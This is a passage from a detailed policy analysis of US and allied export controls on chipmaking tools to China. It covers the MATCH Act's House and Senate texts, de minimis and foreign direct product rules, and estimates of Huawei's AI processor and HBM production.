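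Japan has commercial reasons to hesitate. Huxiu values the 2024 Chinese market at $771 million, and the broker puts Japanese firms' share at 76 percent, or about $590 million a year. That is a small sum for Japan but a large one for companies that must recover heavy research costs from a world market of about $3.3 billion. China can also retaliate against other Japanese chemicals. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking gas.

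The closest thing to a test of a photoresist cutoff came in 2021, when Shin-Etsu halted some deliveries to China, citing production limits. A commentator in Asia Times claims that SMIC's efficiency fell by 20 percent and that YMTC had to delay orders. No company has confirmed those figures, but they suggest how quickly a shortage could affect fabs already running. The columnist in the June article expects large-scale Chinese substitution in advanced chips to take three to five years.

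However, a ban would have to be almost complete to stop China from making AI processors, because they need very little resist. The 1.6 million dies that Huawei wanted in 2026 would take about 107,000 wafers at 20 percent yield. If each wafer needs 80 coats of 2 millilitres, the total is about 17,000 litres, or 17 tonnes. At the early 2026 rate, China imports more than a thousand times that amount from Japan each year. Beijing could reserve a small supply for those chips and let other fabs go short. Smuggling even 17 tonnes would still be hard, because the shipments would have to stay cold and arrive several times a year, and a supplier that tailors its resist to one fab's process knows where that resist is going.

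## Whether Washington controls the supply

The inputs China finds hardest to replace are mostly Dutch or Japanese, including EUV and immersion lithography machines, the tools that coat and develop photoresist, and the photoresist itself. Washington can block the sale of a KLA inspection machine or Cadence software on its own. To block the sale of an ASML machine, it must either apply American law to goods made in the Netherlands or rely on the Dutch government to refuse an export licence. It has done both at different times, and a bill now before Congress would apply American law wherever an ally declines to act.

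### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The Commerce Department can control a foreign machine in four ways under its export regulations. An example of such a machine is an immersion machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands around a light source from Cymer, its American subsidiary. Suppose, in round numbers, that the machine sells for $80 million, the light source accounts for $8 million of that, and no other American part counts.

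The simplest basis for US control is origin, because goods made in the United States stay under American export law wherever they go. This covers a spare light source that Cymer ships from California, but not the finished machine, which is made in the Netherlands. The Commerce Department can therefore already keep American spares away from a restricted Chinese fab.

The next basis is the share of American content. Foreign goods come under American law if their US parts exceed a threshold called the de minimis level, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for China count:

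US share = value of controlled US parts / value of the machine

In the example this is 8 / 80, or 10 percent, so American law does not cover the machine. It would apply only if the controlled parts were worth more than $20 million. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials, hoping to block an EUV sale to China, had checked the machine's US content and found it below the 25 percent threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch government instead. The Dutch government had licensed the sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine.

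In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the threshold for controlled American content to zero for the class of immersion machines that includes ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. A single controlled American part was then enough to bring such a machine under US export rules. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did that in September 2024, so the normal threshold applies again to machines shipped from there.

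The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. It applies to an item if US technology or software produced it directly, or if a factory made it with major equipment that came from US technology. Washington used a version of this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In December 2024 it added a version for chipmaking tools, which also covers tools that contain a chip made with American technology. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, so this version covers almost any modern chipmaking tool, but the Commerce Department exempted tools exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

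The last basis for US control is the person doing the work. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China, even if every machine used is foreign. When the rule came out, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later the Commerce Department exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, so an American engineer at ASML can generally do what Dutch law allows.

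| Basis for control | Result for the example machine, shipped from the Netherlands |
|---|---|
| US origin | Covers American spare parts but not the machine |
| Share of US content | 10 percent, below the 25 percent threshold |
| Foreign direct product rule | Probably covers the machine, but the Netherlands is exempt |
| US persons | ASML's American employees are generally exempt |

American law does not currently stop this sale, largely because Washington chose to exempt its allies. Washington could withdraw the exemptions by regulation, without a new law.

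ASML would probably comply, as it accepted American licensing of the 1970i and 1980i until the Dutch government took over. Dutch customs officers enforce Dutch law and would let the machine leave, but the department could respond by fining ASML or cutting it off from American parts. European companies have tended to obey Washington even when their own governments told them not to. In 2018 the EU forbade its firms to comply with revived American sanctions on Iran, but many of the largest left Iran anyway because they had more business in the United States.

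ASML has a stronger position than those companies did. Intel and other American chipmakers cannot make their most advanced chips without its EUV machines, so cutting ASML off would hurt them too. Washington's threat is most credible if it is narrow. The department could, for example, let Cymer ship light sources to ASML only for machines that will not go to restricted fabs, which would require no claim over the Dutch machine. But Gigaphoton in Japan also makes light sources for immersion machines, so Washington would want Japan's help as well.

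### What each government restricts now

All three governments require licences for the most advanced tools. They differ on older tools, on particular buyers and on servicing.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Licence for any Chinese buyer | Licence; the one granted for China in 2018 lapsed unused | Makes no EUV lithography machines, but controls related tools |
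| Immersion lithography | Licence for the best models; for older ones, depends on the buyer and use | Licence for the NXT:2000i and later since 2023, and the 1970i and 1980i since 2024 | Licence since 2023 |
| Etching and deposition | Licence for advanced types | Some deposition tools | Some of both |
| Inspection | Licence for advanced types | Some types since April 2025 | Some types since 2023 |
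| Other tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Licence | No general restriction | No general restriction |
| Servicing | Restricted at advanced fabs, with exemptions for allied companies' staff | Licences for some parts and software | No general restriction |

Japan's 23 categories cover 11 kinds of deposition tool, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch list names China. Japan requires individual licences for every destination outside a group of trusted countries, and the Dutch rules apply to exports outside the EU. Officials can approve sales that require a licence. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, although the Dutch restrictions already covered most of ASML's newer models.

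American rules go further than Japan's because they also depend on who is buying and what for. If a fab makes advanced chips, an American company needs a licence to sell it even an ordinary etching machine that isn't on any control list. A Japanese company can ship the same fab a similar machine that falls outside Japan's 23 controlled categories, in which case the American company loses the sale and the fab still gets its machine.

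Servicing is the widest gap in Washington's control. Chinese fabs depend on ASML's engineers and software to keep immersion machines accurate enough for advanced chips. Export rules written for new machines do little about the several hundred already in China. Washington can withhold American parts and restrict American companies, but it is mostly up to the Dutch government whether Dutch engineers can service the machines with Dutch parts.

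### Named companies and whole countries

Much of the American system relies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies and other organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Exporters lose fewer sales under entity-based controls than under a countrywide ban, because a company that makes 40 nm chips for washing machines can keep buying tools while SMIC's advanced fabs cannot.

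A Chinese group can set up new subsidiaries faster than officials can list them, then order equipment through them and have them run the fab. Equipment installed in an unrestricted building can also serve a restricted fab. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described a bridge that carries wafers between a restricted SMIC building and an unrestricted one next door. An inspector visiting the unrestricted building would find the equipment where the seller said it was, even if it was processing wafers for the restricted fab.

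Restrictions based on use are also weak because the seller has to know what the fab will make, and a fab can change its products after delivery. SMIC is licensing its most advanced processes to Hua Hong, so machines that Hua Hong bought for older chips could end up making newer ones.

Countrywide controls avoid these problems because they require a licence whoever the buyer is, so the seller does not have to trace owners or predict what a fab will do. But they also restrict many fabs that pose little military risk, and cost toolmakers sales that entity-based rules try to preserve. The extra cost is small for a tool that only a few advanced fabs need, but much larger for immersion machines, which Chinese fabs also use for memory and car chips.

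The department tried to close the ownership gap with its affiliates rule of 29 September 2025. Before then, a company's place on the Entity List did not automatically cover its legally separate subsidiaries. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If two listed companies each owned 30 percent of a fab, the rule would cover it because their combined share was 60 percent. It would not cover a fab whose only listed owner held 49 percent.

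The rule lasted six weeks. After the trade truce between Trump and Xi, the department suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. It was due to return the next day and is back in force unless the department has extended the suspension, so an exporter has to check for a later notice before selling to an unlisted subsidiary. An administration can easily trade away a restriction that exists only in regulation, as it did here, which is one reason the MATCH Act's supporters want a statute.

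### How the MATCH Act would work

The U.S. House's amended bill would give allies time to adopt matching restrictions, then extend American law to exports from those that had not. American officials would have 90 days from enactment to list the chokepoint tools, as the bill defines them, and the Chinese facilities that warrant restriction. They would begin talks with allies immediately, without waiting for the list. After 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to tighten its own rules and report which allied countries had fallen short.

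The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has shorter deadlines. The dates below assume that the bill became law on 1 January 2027.

| Step | Amended House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Identify tools and facilities | 90 days: 1 April | 60 days: 2 March |
| Update Congress on the talks | 120 days: 1 May | 90 days: 1 April |
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 240 days: 29 August | 150 days: 31 May |
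| Deadline with the longest waiver | 300 days: 28 October | 240 days: 29 August |

The press often gives the 150-day deadline, which was also in the original House bill. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still gave it in late November, seven months after the House amendment. If the full waiver were used, the Senate deadline would fall on the same date as the amended House deadline without a waiver. The defence bill contains a negotiated version, so its deadlines could differ from both.

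A House waiver could add at most 60 days, and only once. To grant it, the Commerce Secretary would need the agreement of the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. They would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps towards equivalent controls, and tell Congress what they were doing to prevent stockpiling.

Any long deadline has a serious weakness, which is that it gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. If they kept buying immersion machines at the estimated 2024 rate of 90 a year, they would add about 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. Either would exceed the 7 to 41 machines Huawei would need to meet its 2026 target for AI processors, assuming the machines ran at half speed and yields were 5 to 20 percent. Buyers facing a deadline would probably order faster, although ASML's production capacity would limit how many machines they could get.

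If an ally missed the deadline, the House text would require the department to do three things:

- apply countrywide controls to chokepoint tools exported from that country
- require a licence to service equipment at the Chinese facilities on the list
- prohibit exports to those facilities of anything that American law can be made to cover

The text allows the department to claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine directly or to restrict the American components inside it. It also mentions removing exemptions for allied countries, such as the one that now shields ASML from the foreign direct product rule. Another option is General Prohibition 10, which already bars people from servicing or otherwise dealing in goods they know were exported illegally.

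Both texts set the de minimis level at zero, but the House version counts only "controlled" American content, while the Senate version counts any American content. In the earlier example, the $8 million light source would bring the machine under either version if the light source itself required a licence. If it did not, it could still bring the machine under the Senate version, and the chips inside the machine could bring it under the House version.

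The House and Senate texts also treat servicing differently. The House text would require a licence to service a chokepoint tool anywhere in China, or any covered item at a listed facility. Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The Senate text adds a policy of refusing those licences. The House text doesn't state that policy in its servicing provisions, but it requires officials to certify each year that they judge servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. News reports that the bill would "bar" ASML from servicing its machines therefore describe the likely result, but the legal mechanism is licensing, not an outright ban.

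The list of restricted facilities would cover much more than advanced fabs. It would include Chinese toolmakers, so Japanese and European companies could no longer supply them with parts that American law can cover. That would address the gap McGuire identified in the American restrictions on parts. Swiss valves would test the idea, because Switzerland counts as an allied supplier only if it makes something that officials identify as a chokepoint.

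Fabs already in China would be exempt only while a company based outside the countries of concern owns and operates them. This would protect the existing fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, but not any they build there later.

An ally could end the American controls on its exports by adopting equivalent ones. If the department found that the ally had later weakened them, including by approving too many licences, it would have 60 days to bring the American controls back. Under the House text, the bill also cannot be read as requiring restrictions on American companies alone while allied rules lack the same practical effect. American toolmakers could cite that clause if extending American law failed to stop their foreign rivals. The clause is hard to reconcile with the separate requirement to tighten American rules by the deadline, and a court might have to decide which prevails.

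The House version would expire after five years. If it became law in January 2027, it would end in January 2032, but volume production with Chinese EUV machines is unlikely before the mid-2030s. Congress would need to renew the law to cover that gap, although the department could probably keep many of the restrictions under its general export powers.

### The defence bill and the allies' objections

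Attaching the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill greatly improves its chances of becoming law. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills.

On 8 December the MATCH Act was not yet law, and both chambers and the president still had to act. That morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill too broad and expected it to slip to the next year if lawmakers could not amend it in time. Later that day the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out with a version of the Act in it.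 Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the defense bill that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that it would go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers.

The Dutch government objects mainly to losing control of its own policy. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told reporters before leaving for Washington to lobby against the Match Act (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). He added that the country could not accept the law taking effect. In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to persuade Congress that more restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

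The Dutch have a large commercial interest as well. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. JP Morgan made a more moderate estimate, cutting its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, Darroch reports, because it expects Chinese demand for less advanced tools to dry up if the restrictions take effect. China has provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue. If that share would otherwise have held steady, the cut implies that ASML would lose about half of its Chinese business.

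The EU objects to the procedure. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argues that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them alone, IO+ reports. Japan has at least as much at stake as the Netherlands, because the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Tokyo described its 2023 rules as targeting no particular country. An American law that names China would make that position harder to maintain, even if Japan kept the same list of tools. Beijing condemns the three export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reports.

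The sponsors reply partly in the bills themselves. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives for allies as the best and most sustainable way to align controls, and says adversaries are exploiting gaps in the current system. The House bill stresses a level playing field for toolmakers. On this view, allies keep their sovereignty because they can write their own rules, and American controls apply only if those rules are weaker.

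That reply answers Šefčovič better than it answers Sjoerdsma. The bill provides for consultation, but an ally that consults and then refuses still gets the same restrictions. The sponsors' better argument is about results. Japan's and the Netherlands' controls took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones in 2022–23, and allied governments have had years since to restrict servicing and parts. The Dutch can answer that they extended their controls in 2024 and 2025 without such a law, and that a government under threat may cooperate less on matters American law cannot reach, such as customs checks and intelligence about smuggling.

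### Moving production and removing American parts

American toolmakers already make many of their machines abroad. Lam Research's largest factory is in Malaysia, and Applied Materials has major operations in Singapore. A machine assembled in Malaysia is not automatically of US origin, and its controlled American parts may be worth less than a quarter of its price. A foreign subsidiary is also a separate legal person from its American parent.

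Moving final assembly abroad weakens the two simplest grounds for American control but rarely removes that control. The 2024 foreign direct product rule for tools exempts neither Malaysia nor Singapore. The American parent company is still a US person and cannot help an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, and American engineers usually designed the machine. The rule can therefore be stricter on an American company's Malaysian factory than on a Japanese competitor's factory at home. American firms use this to argue that Washington should restrict their rivals or relax the rules for everyone.

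Critics of export rules that reach foreign companies argue more broadly that foreign toolmakers will remove American parts to escape the rules, and that Chinese buyers will prefer machines without them. They usually cite satellites as a precedent. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer developed a version without controlled American parts, and China launched one on its own rocket in 2007. For chipmaking tools, there is some evidence for the claim about buyers, since Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew faster than its American rivals' up to 2024.

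How strongly toolmakers respond depends on the threshold for American content. Under the 25 percent rule, a company whose machine was 27 percent American could avoid the restrictions by replacing a few parts. With a threshold of zero, it would have to replace every controlled part, and under the MATCH Act's wording it would also need chips from a factory that used no American technology. Replacing Cymer's light source with a Japanese one would not be enough to exempt an immersion machine. A broad rule therefore gives toolmakers little reason to remove a single part from existing machines, but it still gives them a reason to choose non-American suppliers for new ones, especially if they expect the law to lapse or a later administration to relax it.

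## What the restrictions have done to Chinese chip production

A restriction on chipmaking tools has worked if China makes fewer or worse chips than it would have without it. Any claim about the effect therefore depends on a guess about what China would have made if it could still buy every machine it wanted.

China's output is also hard to measure. Huawei uses a network of fabs and shell companies that publish no production figures. Stockpiles delay the effects of a rule, because a processor sold in 2025 may contain parts bought in 2024. Some of the growth since 2022 would have happened anyway, because Chinese subsidies began well before the broad restrictions of October 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP dates the first round of China's national chip fund to 2014 and puts all three rounds at about $100 billion, on top of an estimated $73 billion in direct state funding between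 2014 and 2021.

Solar cell production offers a rough comparison. The machines that make solar cells resemble chipmaking tools but are simpler, and the United States never restricted their export. CSIS points out that China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines, and attributes China's weaker position in chipmaking tools mainly to their far greater complexity. If that is right, China would lag in these tools even without export controls, so the controls explain at most part of the lag.

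### How many AI processors China makes

The best estimates are for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. It based the 2026 estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many processors that memory would support.

| Processor | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
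|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, similar to the kind in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggled HBM from a jump in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. It assumed that the excess revenue came from smuggling and converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

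*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, gives almost the same figure for 2025, 805,000 units. But Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026, because they thought the foreign HBM would run out and Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 processors. That is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the two groups disagree about the other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei later designed the 950PR around it. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and is meant for processing a user's prompt, the part of running a model that depends least on fast memory.

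Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that this includes dies already in inventory. The 910C and both versions of the 950 have two logic dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these processors. Epoch AI's 1.5 million processors would need 3 million dies.

Counting processors also makes China look stronger than it is, because each Ascend is relatively weak. Epoch AI converts output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022, by comparing how many calculations each processor can do per second.

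| | Processors in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

On these estimates, Huawei makes a quarter as many processors as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power, or at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at about 80 percent, which would make the country's total near 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's. China's share of world production must be lower still, because Google, AMD and others also supply AI chips. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, but doesn't explain how it reached that range. Counting only chips made with domestic parts may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's figure.

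### Processors made from stockpiled parts

Sales of Huawei's Ascend processors in 2024 and 2025 are a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can make. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through the company Sophgo. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

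Those dies could have supplied every Ascend processor that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 processors in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together they contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, it would have needed at most 2.8 million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but the sales totals cannot show how many of SMIC's dies ended up in processors.

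Chip output in 2026 is a better test of Chinese production because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June, and Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC. Epoch's estimate of 1.07 million 950s would require more than 2.1 million dies, most of them presumably made in China.

Huawei also began the year with foreign HBM in stock. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. With a fifth lost in packaging, Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used 7.6 million, and the 2.8 million left would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The rest of the 430,000 in the table depends on smuggled memory. The result is very sensitive to Huawei's assumed share. At 70 percent, the remaining stock would be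 enough for only 150,000 processors.

### What limits output now

SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that its capacity for 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These estimates, which they call conservative, exclude the fabs that Huawei is building for itself.

Huawei has also made its logic dies easier to produce by shrinking them from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. If 20 percent of the larger dies work, 38 percent of the smaller ones would work at the same density of random defects. A wafer would then yield about 54 good dies instead of 16. At that rate, with a fifth lost in packaging, making 1.07 million 950 processors would take about 4,100 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. Die yield would have to fall to between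 3 and 4 percent before these processors used all of that capacity.

SMIC has other customers for those wafers. Phone processors use the same lines, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon would need a larger allocation to meet its target. But Beijing could give AI processors priority if it had the memory chips to go with them.

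Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips, compared with three months for similar TSMC processes, so new capacity takes most of a year to increase output.

Most of the evidence points to HBM as the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, China asked the US to relax its HBM restrictions but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Huawei's decision to build half of its 2026 processors around slower memory also suggests that it couldn't get enough HBM. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, the company asked prospective buyers of its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM.

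Chip prices are weaker evidence of the restrictions' effect. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) says Huawei raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). But high-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere, and even Nvidia is cutting the memory in a future processor, so some of the increase would probably have happened without export controls.

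Packaging failures waste dies and memory, but they do not seem to be the main limit on production. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience. The losses may grow as Huawei puts more dies in each package, since one bad connection can then ruin more of these expensive parts.

### CXMT's progress on HBM

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (computers' ordinary working memory), could eventually relieve the shortage. It could process about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, but little of that capacity was for HBM. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

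Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026.

To turn DRAM into HBM, a manufacturer etches deep holes through the dies, fills the holes with copper, thins the wafers and bonds the dies into a stack. The holes are the through-silicon vias that the original MATCH Act singled out. Export rules affect some of these steps much more than others:

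| Step | Leading suppliers | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are; Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Only to a limited extent |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

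The table follows Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking chips. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT cannot freely buy the South Korean company Hanmi's bonding machines for HBM3, a newer generation of HBM, but can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT's clearest gap is therefore in deposition tools for lining and filling the holes. It can cover some of that gap with its stockpile, because it bought years' worth of tools in 2024 when it expected to be put on the Entity List. It was still not on the list in September 2025. Outside packaging companies can also do some of the work, so restricting CXMT alone would not stop Chinese HBM production.

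Huawei is trying another approach. Peddie reports that in February 2027 its researchers will describe a custom high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that bonds five layers of whole wafers together. The rules don't restrict the machines for that kind of bonding.

### Tool purchases and stockpiling

China bought far more chipmaking tools as the rules tightened. The House Select Committee reported in October 2025, using sales data from the five largest toolmakers, that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of the five companies' revenue. ASML sold most of its immersion lithography machines to China in 2024, and most of its older, non-immersion machines in both 2023 and 2024.

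The committee did not accuse the toolmakers of breaking the law, and many of the buyers were unrestricted at the time. At four of the five companies, customers that are restricted today provided 45 percent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. The committee also suspects that Lam moved some sales from restricted companies to newer Chinese ones that Washington had not yet listed.

Advance notice of a rule makes it worthwhile to buy machines early. Borrowing $80 million at 5 percent to buy an immersion machine a year early costs $4 million in interest, which is small compared with the loss from never getting the machine. Early buying is also easier because allied rules lag behind American ones. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs use the interval to place rush orders, for which Japanese sellers charge extra.

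The best-documented case involves high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM restrictions on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that interval, more than half of China's stockpile. At eight stacks per processor, and with a fifth lost in packaging, that is enough for 700,000 of Huawei's 910C, its most advanced processor at the time. Huawei shipped an estimated 653,000 910Cs in 2025, so the month's notice let China import enough memory for about a year of shipments.

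Stockpiling of tools is harder to separate from ordinary expansion. The industry association SEMI (2026) puts Chinese spending on equipment from all suppliers at $49.3 billion in 2025, only 0.5 percent less than in 2024. If the earlier surge had been purely stockpiling, purchases should have dropped once buyers had what they needed. Either fabs were also expanding, or they were still buying early in case of further restrictions.

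Trade statistics can make the American share of these sales look much smaller than it is. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* analysed Chinese customs data for 2025:

| Shipped from | China's imports of chipmaking tools, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up more than 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled |
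| United States | About $2 billion | Down more than 34% |

China's direct imports from the United States were the lowest since 2017, yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Much of the shift away from direct US imports reflects new American-owned factories in Southeast Asia, so rising imports from Malaysia are not in themselves evidence of smuggling. However, the three countries' exports total only $11.1 billion. Sales from factories elsewhere, servicing, and different accounting periods may explain the difference.

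### What the statistical studies found

No published study compares Chinese fabs' output with a good estimate of what they would have made without the controls. Three studies address the question indirectly, using trade data or company accounts.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that Chinese chip production capacity had, "if anything", expanded. The study used monthly export data on 32 types of chip-related product from January 2017 to August 2024. It compared exports to China of products that new American rules covered with exports that the rules did not affect, before and after each of four rounds of restrictions. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, but American tool exports showed no statistically significant change. Tool exports from other countries rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year.

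The increase in other countries' exports became visible about eight months after a restriction. For the October 2022 rules, that would be June 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch restrictions began. This timing fits the explanation that buyers rushed to order before those restrictions, but the increase lasted too long for a brief rush to explain all of it.

Bonnet and colleagues interpret the result as a side effect of the American rules. Their method controls for changes in China's overall trade with each country and in each country's overall exports of a product, but not for a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking tools specifically, which subsidies might have caused even without the rules. Customs categories also combine machines that the rules cover with older ones that they do not, so the totals could rise even if China lost the most advanced tools, provided it bought enough of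 the others. The study is good evidence that the rules did not reduce China's overall supply of tools, but weak evidence about its supply of advanced ones.

Company accounts suggest a much larger effect. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that had not been listed, or had not been listed yet. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so listed companies generally shrank without failing.

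Applying the 58 percent to SMIC would be a mistake. The sample covers every listed industry, and the average company in it had only about 640 employees and 700 million yuan in revenue before it was listed. Companies needed at least three years of accounts after listing to be included, and the data end in 2024, so the study leaves out most companies listed in 2023 or 2024. Albertson and colleagues also warn that they cannot systematically see whether a listed company created new affiliates. If a chip group moved its business to an unlisted affiliate, the listed company would appear to shrink even if the group's production did not.

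An older American rule provides a better control group. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and imports from all countries combined fell by 55.4 percent. Other suppliers replaced only part of the loss, whereas Bonnet and colleagues found a large increase in imports from other countries after the recent rules. An American restriction can therefore reduce a target country's total supply, but the goods restricted in 2007 were too different from today's chipmaking tools for us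 to estimate the size of the effect on those tools.

### How much delay the tool controls explain

Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of 300,000, if it had enough HBM for every advanced logic die. The calculation removes the memory shortage but leaves SMIC's capacity unchanged, so it mostly measures the effect of withholding finished HBM and shows little about how many dies SMIC could have made with unrestricted tools.

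McGuire argues that SMIC's technology and capacity are worse than they would be with free access to tools, but gives no figure. His clearest example is Fujian Jinhua, a young memory maker with few machines that nearly went out of business after the United States cut it off in 2018. Even so, Epoch AI expects Fujian Jinhua to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

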